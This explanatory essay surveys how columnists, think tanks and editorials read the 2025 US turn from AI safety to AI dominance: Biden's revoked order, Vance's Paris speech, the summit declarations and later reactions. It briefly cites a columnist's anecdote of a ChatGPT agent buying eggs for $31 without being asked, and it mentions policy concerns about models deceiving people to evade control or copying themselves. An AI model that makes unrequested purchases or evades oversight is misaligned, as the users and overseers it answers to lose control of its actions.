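# How columnists read the US turn from AI safety to AI dominance in 2025

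## The three policy steps and the opinion writing about them

In 2025 the US government changed how it talked about artificial intelligence (AI). Officials under President Joe Biden had presented AI policy mainly as a way to prevent serious harm, up to and including people losing control of AI systems (the safety framing). Officials under President Donald Trump presented it mainly as a contest that the United States must win, chiefly against China (the dominance framing). The change came in three steps. On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race".

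Newspaper columnists, editorial boards and other opinion writers argued over each step. They disagreed about whether the turn was wise, and about whether the case for AI safety was over or people had begun to make it in terms of national strength. The policy documents do not quite show a straight switch from safety to dominance.

### What Biden ordered

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, when, as Shepardson noted in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), lawmakers had failed to pass AI legislation. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection,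 privacy, visas for AI researchers and the government's own use of AI. The provisions on catastrophic risk are in its fourth section.

They applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. In practice that meant frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The definition lists three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale; and evading human control through deception. Biden's former deputy chief of staff has said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI made the president more worried,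 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on these models. They had to describe their training runs, say who held the model's weights (its parameters after training) and how they protected those weights from theft, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government's standards agency wrote its own guidance, the companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events or replicate itself. An interim threshold covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report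 those too. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

The section also gave the standards agency 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats, and the Department of Homeland Security had to study how people might misuse AI to make such weapons. Federal agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen orders for dangerous sequences.

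All this supported pre-release testing, in which a frontier model is checked for dangerous abilities before a company offers it to the public. But the reporting rules only required companies to inform the government, and gave no official the power to stop a release. The opening paragraphs of Biden's text also contain language that Trump later used, calling on the United States to lead in AI "for the sake of our security, economy, and society".

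### What Trump revoked, and what he put in its place

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 contains no argument about AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The reasons given at the top concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy.

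Columnists who wanted an argument for the repeal had to look to the campaign. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order because it hindered innovation and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, promoted "Radical Leftwing ideas". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump backer, had complained that the United States was holding itself back while China pressed ahead. A writer who cheered the repeal might have objected to the order's sections on discrimination and bias or to government scrutiny of powerful models, which are quite different complaints. Some of the order's critics were themselves vague. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, thought the order was too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and said that he and others strongly agreed with parts of it.

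Rescinding Biden's order had less practical effect than symbolic effect. Agencies had already written most of the reports it asked for, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". The US AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing frontier models, survived, though it was renamed in June 2025. David Robusto explained in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* that the Commerce Department had set up the institute under its own older powers, so rescinding the order did not abolish it.

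The duty to share test results did end. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates its end to 20 January, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also described it as in force until that day. But the Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed in September 2024 to make the duty a regular requirement, so Robusto says Trump's general freeze on new regulations paused requirements that were still "theoretical". The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely because the companies' exchanges with the government were confidential and outsiders know little about how they worked. The safest reading is that Trump ended a new and legally unsettled arrangement, and that no outsider could say how much good it had done.

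Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed a replacement. The new order commits the United States to maintaining and extending its "global AI dominance", and gives the purposes as a secure nation, a competitive economy and human flourishing (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite its rules on how agencies use and buy AI. The word "safe" appears only once in the new order, in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

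*Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) quotes a White House statement accusing Biden of imposing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on AI companies. Alondra Nelson, who had run Biden's science office, called Trump's order "backward looking" because it had agencies review work that was already helping people. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation saw it as a placeholder until the administration had a strategy. On the text alone he was right, since the order announced a goal but left open whether testing models for dangerous abilities served or obstructed that goal.

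### Vance in Paris

Vance gave the first long public statement of the new position in a speech of about fifteen minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the audience near the start that he would talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier conference. He thought conferences on new technology tend to be too self-conscious and too averse to risk.

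He then promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that the government would avoid regulation that could kill the industry as it took off, that AI systems would be free of ideological bias, and that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them. His best-known line was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building power plants and chip plants. In context, he was assuming there is a contest and claiming how to win it, though the line quoted alone sounds like a verdict on whether AI is dangerous.

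Vance also questioned the motives of those asking for regulation. He said the loudest demands very often come from companies that already lead the market, and that when one of them asks for safety rules, a government should ask whom the rules would benefit. Economists call this worry regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies they were meant to restrain. Vance had some evidence for it, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had welcomed outside oversight under Biden, and Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon had joined a coalition asking Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. But a rule can both benefit a large company and prevent a disaster, so his argument is a reason to read proposals closely and has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

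Vance criticized Europe most sharply. He attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, as a means of policing "so-called misinformation". He also attacked the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, for costs that drive small firms to block European users. Responding to reports that foreign governments might put more pressure on American technology companies, he warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". Neither law is about catastrophic risk. Vance was combining content moderation, privacy and AI safety into one complaint about regulation, much as Biden's order had combined discrimination and bioweapons into one idea of safety.

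Vance did speak of danger in the speech, but he located it in other countries. Without naming China, he described authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he told of holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. That is close to the race argument, the claim that the worst AI outcome is a rival getting the most powerful systems first, so moving fast is itself a protection.

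He then qualified all of this, saying his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". This committed him to nothing, and he gave no example of a concern that would stay. But the qualification makes it harder to quote him as someone who thought the risks were imaginary.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The conference Vance was dismissing took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control as special concerns.

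A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, tried to make that more concrete. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). It described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving terrorists or other non-state groups real help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The United States signed the statement, but China, which attended the summit, did not. The ministers planned to work out thresholds for such risks and have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, called this "Phase Two" of the safety agenda. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul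 Summit* reported that sixteen companies also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate.

Almost none of this reached the Paris declaration of February 2025. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada has a good deal on access to AI, jobs, energy and the environment. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the two earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments and promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity. The declaration does not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds promised in Seoul.

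Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to Canada's list of signatories (other counts differ by one). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for largely different reasons. According to Laura Caroli in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* complained that the text offered too little clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". A columnist who treats the American refusal as a rejection of AI safety has therefore misread the document, which contained hardly anything about safety.

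The hosts had taken safety off the programme before Vance arrived. President Emmanuel Macron wanted a summit about optimism and investment. He invited more than a thousand people, whereas Bletchley had capped attendance at a hundred, and announced over €109 billion for French AI. DW reported that in his closing address he too favoured cutting red tape, though he still saw a need for regulation. Researchers discussed loss of control at side events while the leaders spoke about growth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The American turn was the most visible part of a wider change in mood, and writers who blame or credit Washington for all of it overstate its role.

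### The Action Plan

Trump's advisers produced the plan on 23 July, 181 days after he asked for it. It contains more than 100 policy directives to federal agencies, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Trump signed three executive orders along with it. One restricts federal purchases of language models to those that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, one speeds up data centre construction, and one promotes exports of American AI. The plan also has passages on evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, and commentators soon disagreed about how significant those passages were.

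### Who was writing

Five kinds of writer published opinion about these events. Staff columnists write regularly for a publication under their own names and speak only for themselves. Editorial boards write unsigned editorials that give the newspaper's own view, so when a board changes its mind about AI, the newspaper's position changes. Guest writers contribute single signed pieces, known as op-eds, which the newspaper may not agree with. Many of these writers are executives, former officials or academics with a stake in the outcome. Newsletter writers publish directly to subscribers without a newspaper's editors, often at great length and for readers who already know the field. Think-tank commentators work for policy institutes, and readers who know the institute can often guess their conclusions.

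Two think tank papers on the Paris summit show that an institute's outlook is only a partial guide to what it will write. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from a free-market institute in Washington, praised Vance's speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European precaution. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from a defence institute in London, treated the loss of political momentum behind AI safety as a danger. It looked for signs of continuing support elsewhere, including Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration, which it thought could be read as a defence of the Bletchley legacy. A reader who knew the two institutes' outlooks could have predicted the praise and the worry fairly well, but not that both would see much the same change in the politics.

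### Three questions for a column

That last point suggests taking a column apart before asking whose side it is on. A reader can put three questions to it:

- Does the writer think catastrophic risk is real?
- Does the writer think the safety argument is politically finished?
- Is the reason given for action harm to people, or the strength of a nation?

Writers often accept one danger from AI and reject another. The most extreme claim is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Someone can find that absurd and still expect a chatbot to help a terrorist with a pathogen. "AI safety" covers both, so a columnist who mocks the phrase may be mocking only one of them.

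Whether the safety argument is finished is a question about politics in Washington and other capitals, and the answer need not follow from how dangerous AI is. Caroli, for example, wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents, but also that the risks and the need for guardrails had grown enormously since Bletchley. Someone else might think the danger is invented and still fear that the regulators will be back within a year. The claim that the argument is finished is also partly a forecast, so later events can show it to be wrong, whereas a single year's events can do much less to settle whether AI might one day escape control.

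The reason given for action is the easiest of the three to miss, because writers can support the same measure for different reasons. Biden's order made companies report how they protected model weights from theft. A writer in the safety framing would defend that rule because stolen weights could end up with someone who strips out the safeguards and builds a weapon. A writer in the dominance framing would defend it because the thief might be China, and Vance promised in Paris to protect American AI from such theft.

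Both "ended" and "adapted" can therefore be true of one column. Its writer may believe that no American politician will get anywhere in the near future by warning of catastrophe, that summits like Bletchley are over, and that the phrase "AI safety" now loses votes, which amounts to judging that the argument has ended in its 2023 form. The same writer may keep the concern but justify it in a new way, asking for tests of whether frontier models can help build biological weapons because a great power should know what its own technology can do before its enemies find out.

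Some concerns are easier to raise than others after that change. Bioweapons, hacking and stolen weights fit easily into talk of national strength because they all involve an enemy. A model that deceives its own developers fits less easily, since it can be dangerous without one. A writer can still call it a threat to the nation, but the remedy may be to slow down, which is the very danger that supporters of the race argument warn about.

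## The view that safety had been abandoned, at great risk

Most of the alarmed columns appeared during the Paris summit or in the week after it. Their writers saw the American turn as a decision to give up on safety and expected people to be harmed as a result. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, made the most practical version of this argument. The Taipei Times reprinted her column, and the Deccan Herald ran it on 15 February 2025 under a headline about the summit's "pinky promises".

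### What Olson wanted from Paris

Olson compared the Paris declaration with the two previous summits. At Bletchley Park and Seoul, she wrote, large AI companies had committed to test their systems with a new international network of government safety institutes. The Paris text was 799 words long, mostly about economic opportunity, and offered "hazy goals" such as making AI trustworthy. She found it mind-boggling that the United States thought even this too onerous.

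She also answered Vance's warning that regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. She pointed out that American AI is already well established, since Nvidia has an effective monopoly on the chips and Microsoft and Alphabet control much of the cloud computing. That is a fair point, although Vance had also spoken up for start-ups and graduate students, who are not in Nvidia's position. Her guess at why the Americans refused to sign is less convincing. She blamed growing paranoia about China after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that she rated as good as the latest ChatGPT. But the Americans reportedly objected to multilateral bodies and the language of inclusivity, which had little to do with DeepSeek.

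Her demands went further than anything the United States had dropped. She wanted companies to be required to run safety tests before releasing a new system and to share the results. She also wanted clearer thresholds, so that a system reaching a certain level of reasoning or speed would trigger further audits, and a deadline for writing binding international law. Biden's order could not block a release, and the Bletchley and Seoul commitments were voluntary, as she says. By her account, then, the Paris summit lost promises she already thought inadequate and a chance to turn them into rules.

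To explain the urgency, she gave the example of seatbelts, which governments made compulsory in the 1960s only after thousands of people had died on the roads. She added that putting growth before safety "would sound ludicrous if the topic were healthcare, aviation or social media". Healthcare and aviation support her argument, because companies generally have to show that a drug or an airliner is safe before they sell it, which is what she wants for AI. The social media example weakens it, because governments let social media grow for years with few rules, and few people in power found that ludicrous at the time.

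A different problem with the seatbelt story is that governments acted on cars after people had already died, while Olson's example from AI is an unrequested purchase. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post writer, asked a ChatGPT agent to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including fees and tip. Olson concedes that this may not be as bad as havoc in power grids or financial markets. To connect the two, she needs an argument about where the abilities of these systems are heading, which she mostly assumes rather than makes.

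### A bet on coming first

The Week's *The AI arms race*, a digest of press comment on the summit, quotes the Financial Times as calling the administration's course "a potentially reckless bet" that the United States can master AI before anyone else and that nothing will go wrong on the way.

Those are two separate conditions, which makes the phrase harder to answer than most of what the alarmed writers produced. Going faster improves the odds of being first, but it may also make an accident more likely, because there is less time to look for faults. Someone can accept everything Vance said about China and still want to know how he weighs being first against avoiding an accident. The point does not depend on existential risk, since any sufficiently serious accident would lose the bet. But the phrase is qualified by "potentially", and the bet could be sensible if the chance of an accident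 is small or if a rival's lead would be very dangerous. The quoted words include no estimate of either.

The Irish Times (2025) argued in an editorial on the summit that the struggle for competitive advantage now trumped "concerns over safety and individual rights". It criticized the Trump administration's distaste for multilateral agreements, but much of the editorial is about Europe's attempt to spend its way back into contention. It compared the European Union's newly announced €50 billion, and another €150 billion from companies and investors, with half a trillion dollars of planned American infrastructure. It also noted that China had signed the Paris declaration in favour of open, transparent and ethical AI, although the Chinese government is not well known for those principles. Signing the declaration was therefore poor evidence of concern for safety.

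Vincent Ginis, writing in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard, explained why competition might be dangerous in itself. He reasoned that the big risks of AI require countries to act together, because no country can stop others from building a certain kind of system or cope alone when whole industries become redundant. Once governments see AI as a strategic asset, he argued, they focus on who owns it and who is ahead, and they treat AI companies as national assets. He expected this to lead to less transparency, weaker regulation and more backroom deals. The technology would then be safe, in the short term, "for the states that own it".

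Ginis compared this to *Don't Look Up*, the film in which the world ignores an approaching catastrophe because political and economic interests come first. The comparison makes his case look simpler than it is, because the scientists in the film can identify the threat. Ginis admits that scientists in Paris disagreed about whether to fear criminals, autonomous systems, excessive intelligence or nothing much, and that this let politicians pick the story that suited them. The disagreement doesn't undermine his argument about competition, but he gives too little support for his confidence that "the threat is real."

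### How quickly the mood changed

Pieter Haeck of Politico noted how quickly leaders' concerns had changed. Fifteen months before the Paris summit, they had gone to Bletchley Park wondering whether AI could make humanity extinct. In The Week's summary of his piece, such worries were now "terribly passé". Haeck counted only three mentions of safety in the Paris declaration. In *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025), a Politico newsletter, he and two colleagues found that Macron, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the British technology secretary Peter Kyle all cared much more about winning the AI race than about extinction. These observations show that worrying about extinction had gone out of fashion among leaders, but they don't show that the leaders were wrong.

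Kevin Roose of the New York Times noticed the same thing before Vance spoke. In *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025), he reported that the organizers had sidelined the "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. He wrote that this happened because Macron and his staff had chosen to emphasize the positive side of AI, and because the industry seemed to be realizing that policymakers get more excited about AI when they aren't worried that it will kill them.

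Roose was still unsure what Washington would do, and one AI executive described the administration to him as "high variance". He mentioned the repeal of Biden's order, but found some people in Paris hoping that Elon Musk, who has voiced fears of AI getting out of control, would persuade Trump to be cautious. Others expected Andreessen and his allies to win.

Roose was most alarmed that officials were moving too slowly for the pace of AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had just said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across many domains, could arrive within five years. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected it sooner. Yet the officials Roose heard were discussing "multi-stakeholder engagement". He compared them to people on horseback trying to fit seatbelts to a passing Lamborghini.

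Olson also used the example of seatbelts, but she thought governments were unwilling to act, whereas Roose thought they were too slow, writing rules for systems that were already several years old. If he is right, her binding thresholds might be out of date before anyone finished drafting them. Roose did not claim to have a remedy, and he acknowledged that the executives' forecasts could be badly wrong.

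### The "anti-safety summit" and the "safety winter"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI and believes that machines smarter than people could well kill everyone, went further than any of the newspaper writers. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he described the meeting as coordination against safety, called Vance's speech "suicidal", and concluded that the hope raised at Bletchley that governments would act together seemed to be dead.

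Mowshowitz was angry about different things from most of the others, though. He despised the Paris declaration partly because it dealt with market concentration and the job market, and he thought Britain was right not to sign it. Ginis counted mass unemployment and disinformation among the risks that "AI safety" had once covered. Laurent Duraisin, in the Luxembourg paper Le Quotidien, asked whether everyone had lost their minds, and according to The Week he was thinking of deepfakes and fraud. These writers agreed that governments were neglecting safety, but a summit that satisfied Duraisin could still have infuriated Mowshowitz.

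The phrase "AI safety winter" comes from a RUSI commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet on how to avert one. It echoes "AI winter", the name for periods when funding for AI research and interest in it fell. As evidence, they describe how the French ran the event. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks (written plans for what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous) got no slot on the programme to present them. The organizers also sidelined the hundred or so scientists behind the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI risk that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

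Campos and Touzet spent about half their piece on how the AI safety winter might end. They saw promise in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models and in Britain's continued spending on its own institute, and imagined the two forming a bloc that promoted itself as the home of safe AI. Future summits could run on two tracks, one for the most advanced models and one for opportunities. If that failed, they suggested a new forum, citing the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology, where Cold War rivals began by sharing knowledge about civilian uses and ended up with a place to discuss the dangers. The precedent is encouraging, but it depended on governments that wanted to talk.

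They were charitable in suggesting that Britain may have refused to sign in order to defend Bletchley. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whose posts Mowshowitz quotes at length, joked that Britain's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. The British government denied that it was currying favour.

### Had the government stopped testing?

Alarmed writers often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the US government had stopped testing AI models, that international cooperation was over, and that nobody could bring up AI safety any more.

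Mowshowitz came closest to the claim about testing. He argued that voluntary promises by companies can work only if there are few companies, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they are doing, and someone can step in before things get out of hand. He thought only the first condition roughly held. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models, so the United States lacked even basic transparency. He accused the administration of not wanting to know what was going on. Roose said only that the repealed order had "laid out a testing program". Olson complained that testing had never been compulsory, but did not say it had stopped.

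Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, from three sources, that the institute's technical staff would not travel to Paris with Vance. Their absence suggests something about who had influence in Washington, but it is weak evidence about the work they were doing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was as dismayed by the Paris summit as anyone, but he supplied the best evidence that safety had not been abandoned. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* he described the American and British institutes' work on testing frontier models before release as "ongoing", and noted that the United States still chaired the international network of institutes. Companies were also still writing safety frameworks. Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, welcomed new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action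 Summit* (2025), but complained that Mistral, the French company Macron was promoting, had promised one in Seoul and not delivered it. Mowshowitz read several of the frameworks and was pleasantly surprised by Microsoft's, which uses the same computing threshold as the order Trump had just revoked.

The claim that testing had stopped was wrong in February 2025, though the US government no longer legally required companies to share the results. Mowshowitz's point about transparency still holds, because companies with the most to hide will volunteer the least information.

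### Had cooperation ended?

The evidence for this claim was much better. Frank Hersey of MLex, a news service that covers regulation, saw an early draft of the Paris declaration. He reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025) that the draft referred to "clear monitoring" of progress on the commitments that companies had made at the earlier summits. In the final version, the signatories merely noted those commitments, and the text no longer mentioned the work of the network of safety institutes. Like Ginis, Hersey concluded that governments were now concentrating on national competition at the expense of global risks, but he could support the argument with the changes between the two texts.

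Other writers based their case mainly on the missing signatures. In India, which co-hosted the summit, The Tribune's *Tread warily on AI* saw a "deep schism" and wanted no compromise on regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of deep fractures. Giulia Torchio and Francesco Tasin (2025) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, were more careful. In *The Paris Summit*, they called the refusals to sign a crisis of multilateralism but left open whether this was the "death knell" for international AI governance. They still thought the summits were the best hope for coordination.

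That caution was justified. Even Mowshowitz, who had declared the summit dream dead, wrote in the same piece that he did not think "all future international cooperation" was dead, and that governments could reverse course quickly if a crisis forced them to. Wildeford listed new safety bodies in France, India and China, though he warned that they were mostly existing organizations under a new name, without much new money. Vance had said that America wanted to partner with everyone in the room, provided that international rules fostered AI rather than strangling it. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries on security. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who sat on the summit's steering committee, told Politico's newsletter it was "stunning" that talk of safe and reliable AI had been left to the Chinese.

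The remaining cooperation was either between technical bodies or limited to offers that nobody had yet accepted. Leaders had stopped making commitments to each other about catastrophic risk. Olson hoped a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, would produce firmer oversight, but Wildeford expected the next summit in the series, to be hosted by India, to repeat the French approach.

### Could anyone still raise the subject?

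Mowshowitz and Ó hÉigeartaigh both said, in effect, that the United States had tried to make existential risk unmentionable. Both relied on a report in The Times of London. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary, the newspaper reported that the Americans had insisted that the Paris declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio and Tasin describe the same three objections.

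If that is right, the American refusal to sign is harder to defend. American negotiators had apparently helped to remove safety from the declaration, and then refused to sign what was left because of its language on diversity. This sequence incensed Mowshowitz, and it is the most damaging evidence the alarmed writers produced about Washington's conduct in Paris.

The French also played down the risks. Roose noted that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, attacked "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organizers had "excised" discussion of risk, leaving researchers to present their work on security threats in hastily booked hotels. The safety report was relegated to a back room. Hersey wrote that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister, told its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, that it was "very, very long" and that she had managed the first 100 of its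 400 pages.

Still, "unsayable" is too strong. Hassabis and Amodei talked freely about the arrival of human-level AI that same week, and Bengio and Amodei criticized the summit in public. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle, whom Haeck and his colleagues had listed among the leaders more interested in the race, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, the prospect that frightened Roose and Mowshowitz, and concluded that Europe should accelerate. The subject had become unfashionable on official stages, and negotiators had kept it out of one diplomatic text.

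### What Vance left room for

One reply to the alarmed reading is that Vance himself said he was not dismissing every safety concern. Chloe Autio, a policy consultant who attended the speech, told Politico's newsletter that it was "a lot more balanced" than some people had expected. But the newsletter links that surprise to his remarks about workers and competition, which do little to address concerns about bioweapons.

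The sentence after Vance's caveat does not help much either, because it returns to opportunity. *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* quotes it in full. Having said that focus matters, he asked his audience to focus on the chance "to catch lightning in a bottle".

Mowshowitz overreached in the other direction when he took Vance's phrase "could be conceived as dangerous, like AI" to imply that AI is not dangerous at all. Vance's sword story and his warnings about hostile governments show that he believed in some dangers. But he said nothing about the one Mowshowitz cares about most, a system that causes harm without any enemy directing it.

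Wildeford offered the most useful response, because he shared the alarm about advanced AI but still agreed with much of the speech. He thought Vance was right that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, that the most powerful systems should be built in the United States, that the country should not go it alone, and that Europe over-regulates technology. He was also glad that neither the United States nor Britain had signed. But he objected that optimism does not make the risks disappear, and he thought Vance had the politics of regulation backwards, since the largest technology companies mostly lobby against rules. Mowshowitz made the same point more forcefully and claimed that the companies were even more hostile to rules in private than in public. This lobbying is evidence against Vance's suspicion of regulatory capture, though companies can welcome oversight in general and still fight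 each particular bill.

Wildeford also warned against reading too much into one week. He wrote that opinion about AI had been different in each of the previous four years, and he expected it to be different again in 2026.

### Not only an American turn

The other good reply is that Europe had turned as well. Macron told the summit that Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", a line Mark Scott highlighted in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Scott thought competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers everywhere. Computer Weekly reported that von der Leyen promised to cut red tape. Within hours of her speech, according to Hersey, the Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, a law on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

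Company leaders shared this mood. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The journalist Robert Wright recalled that Pichai had called for international regulation in 2023. In a newsletter that (Roughly) Daily's *Look before you ere you leap* reproduces at length, Wright called the administration's approach reckless but admitted that the rest of the summit had not sounded very different.

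The change had also begun before Trump's election. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that South Korea had dropped the word "safety" from its summit's name. Carnegie advised France that many countries worried most about missing AI's opportunities, and that openness and innovation would inspire them more than future risks.

Most of the better alarmed writers knew this. Mowshowitz blamed France at length, and suggested that Macron's government was repeating the talking points of Mistral, one of whose co-founders used to work with Macron. So the reply corrects who was responsible but doesn't make the danger any smaller. If AI is as risky as these writers think, it is worse for every major government to lose interest in the risk than for only one to. The Financial Times's bet also looks worse, because a country that speeds up while its rivals do the same takes the same risk of an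 accident for a smaller lead.

The reply is also dated, because Vance had plenty of company in February 2025 and the United States had less by late 2026. In September 2026 Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted him even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. On 9 November Macron hosted the signing of a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, where he spoke of "real risks to our collective security". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that six countries and a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed it. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, though the call sets no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

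## The view that the turn was a needed correction

Vance's speech delighted many other writers, most of them on the American or British right. The next morning The Free Press, an American opinion site, called it a "very good speech" in its daily digest. The writer, who did not expect politicians to understand technology, thought Vance did. Paul Steidler, in *The Reverberations of J.D. Vance’s Landmark AI Speech*, compared it with President Kennedy's 1962 speech on sending a man to the moon and thought Vance's might be far more important.

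Columnists who applauded the turn made four arguments. They said that regulation slows growth, that safety rules protect the largest companies, that "safety" had become a cover for political control of speech, and that Europe shows the harm caution does. These arguments don't depend on one another, and some of Vance's admirers accepted one and rejected the rest.

### A new alliance on the right

The Free Press writer saw in the speech a "new MAGA fusionism", a mix of nationalism and techno-optimism that the writer considered typical of Trump's second term. "Fusionism" first referred to the Cold War alliance between free-market and traditionalist conservatives, which William F. Buckley's magazine *National Review* helped hold together. In *JD Vance*, a satirical column for The American Spectator, Itxu Díaz thought Vance's attack on meddling governments sounded like Buckley.

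In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, published in The Daily Signal, Wesley Hodges (2025) set out what the alliance wanted. Hodges was acting director of the technology policy centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He thought Vance had warned Europe to replace its "regressive overemphasis on AI safety" with a focus on opportunity, Silicon Valley to accept American values or "invite judgment", and China that the United States would block its misuse of American technology.

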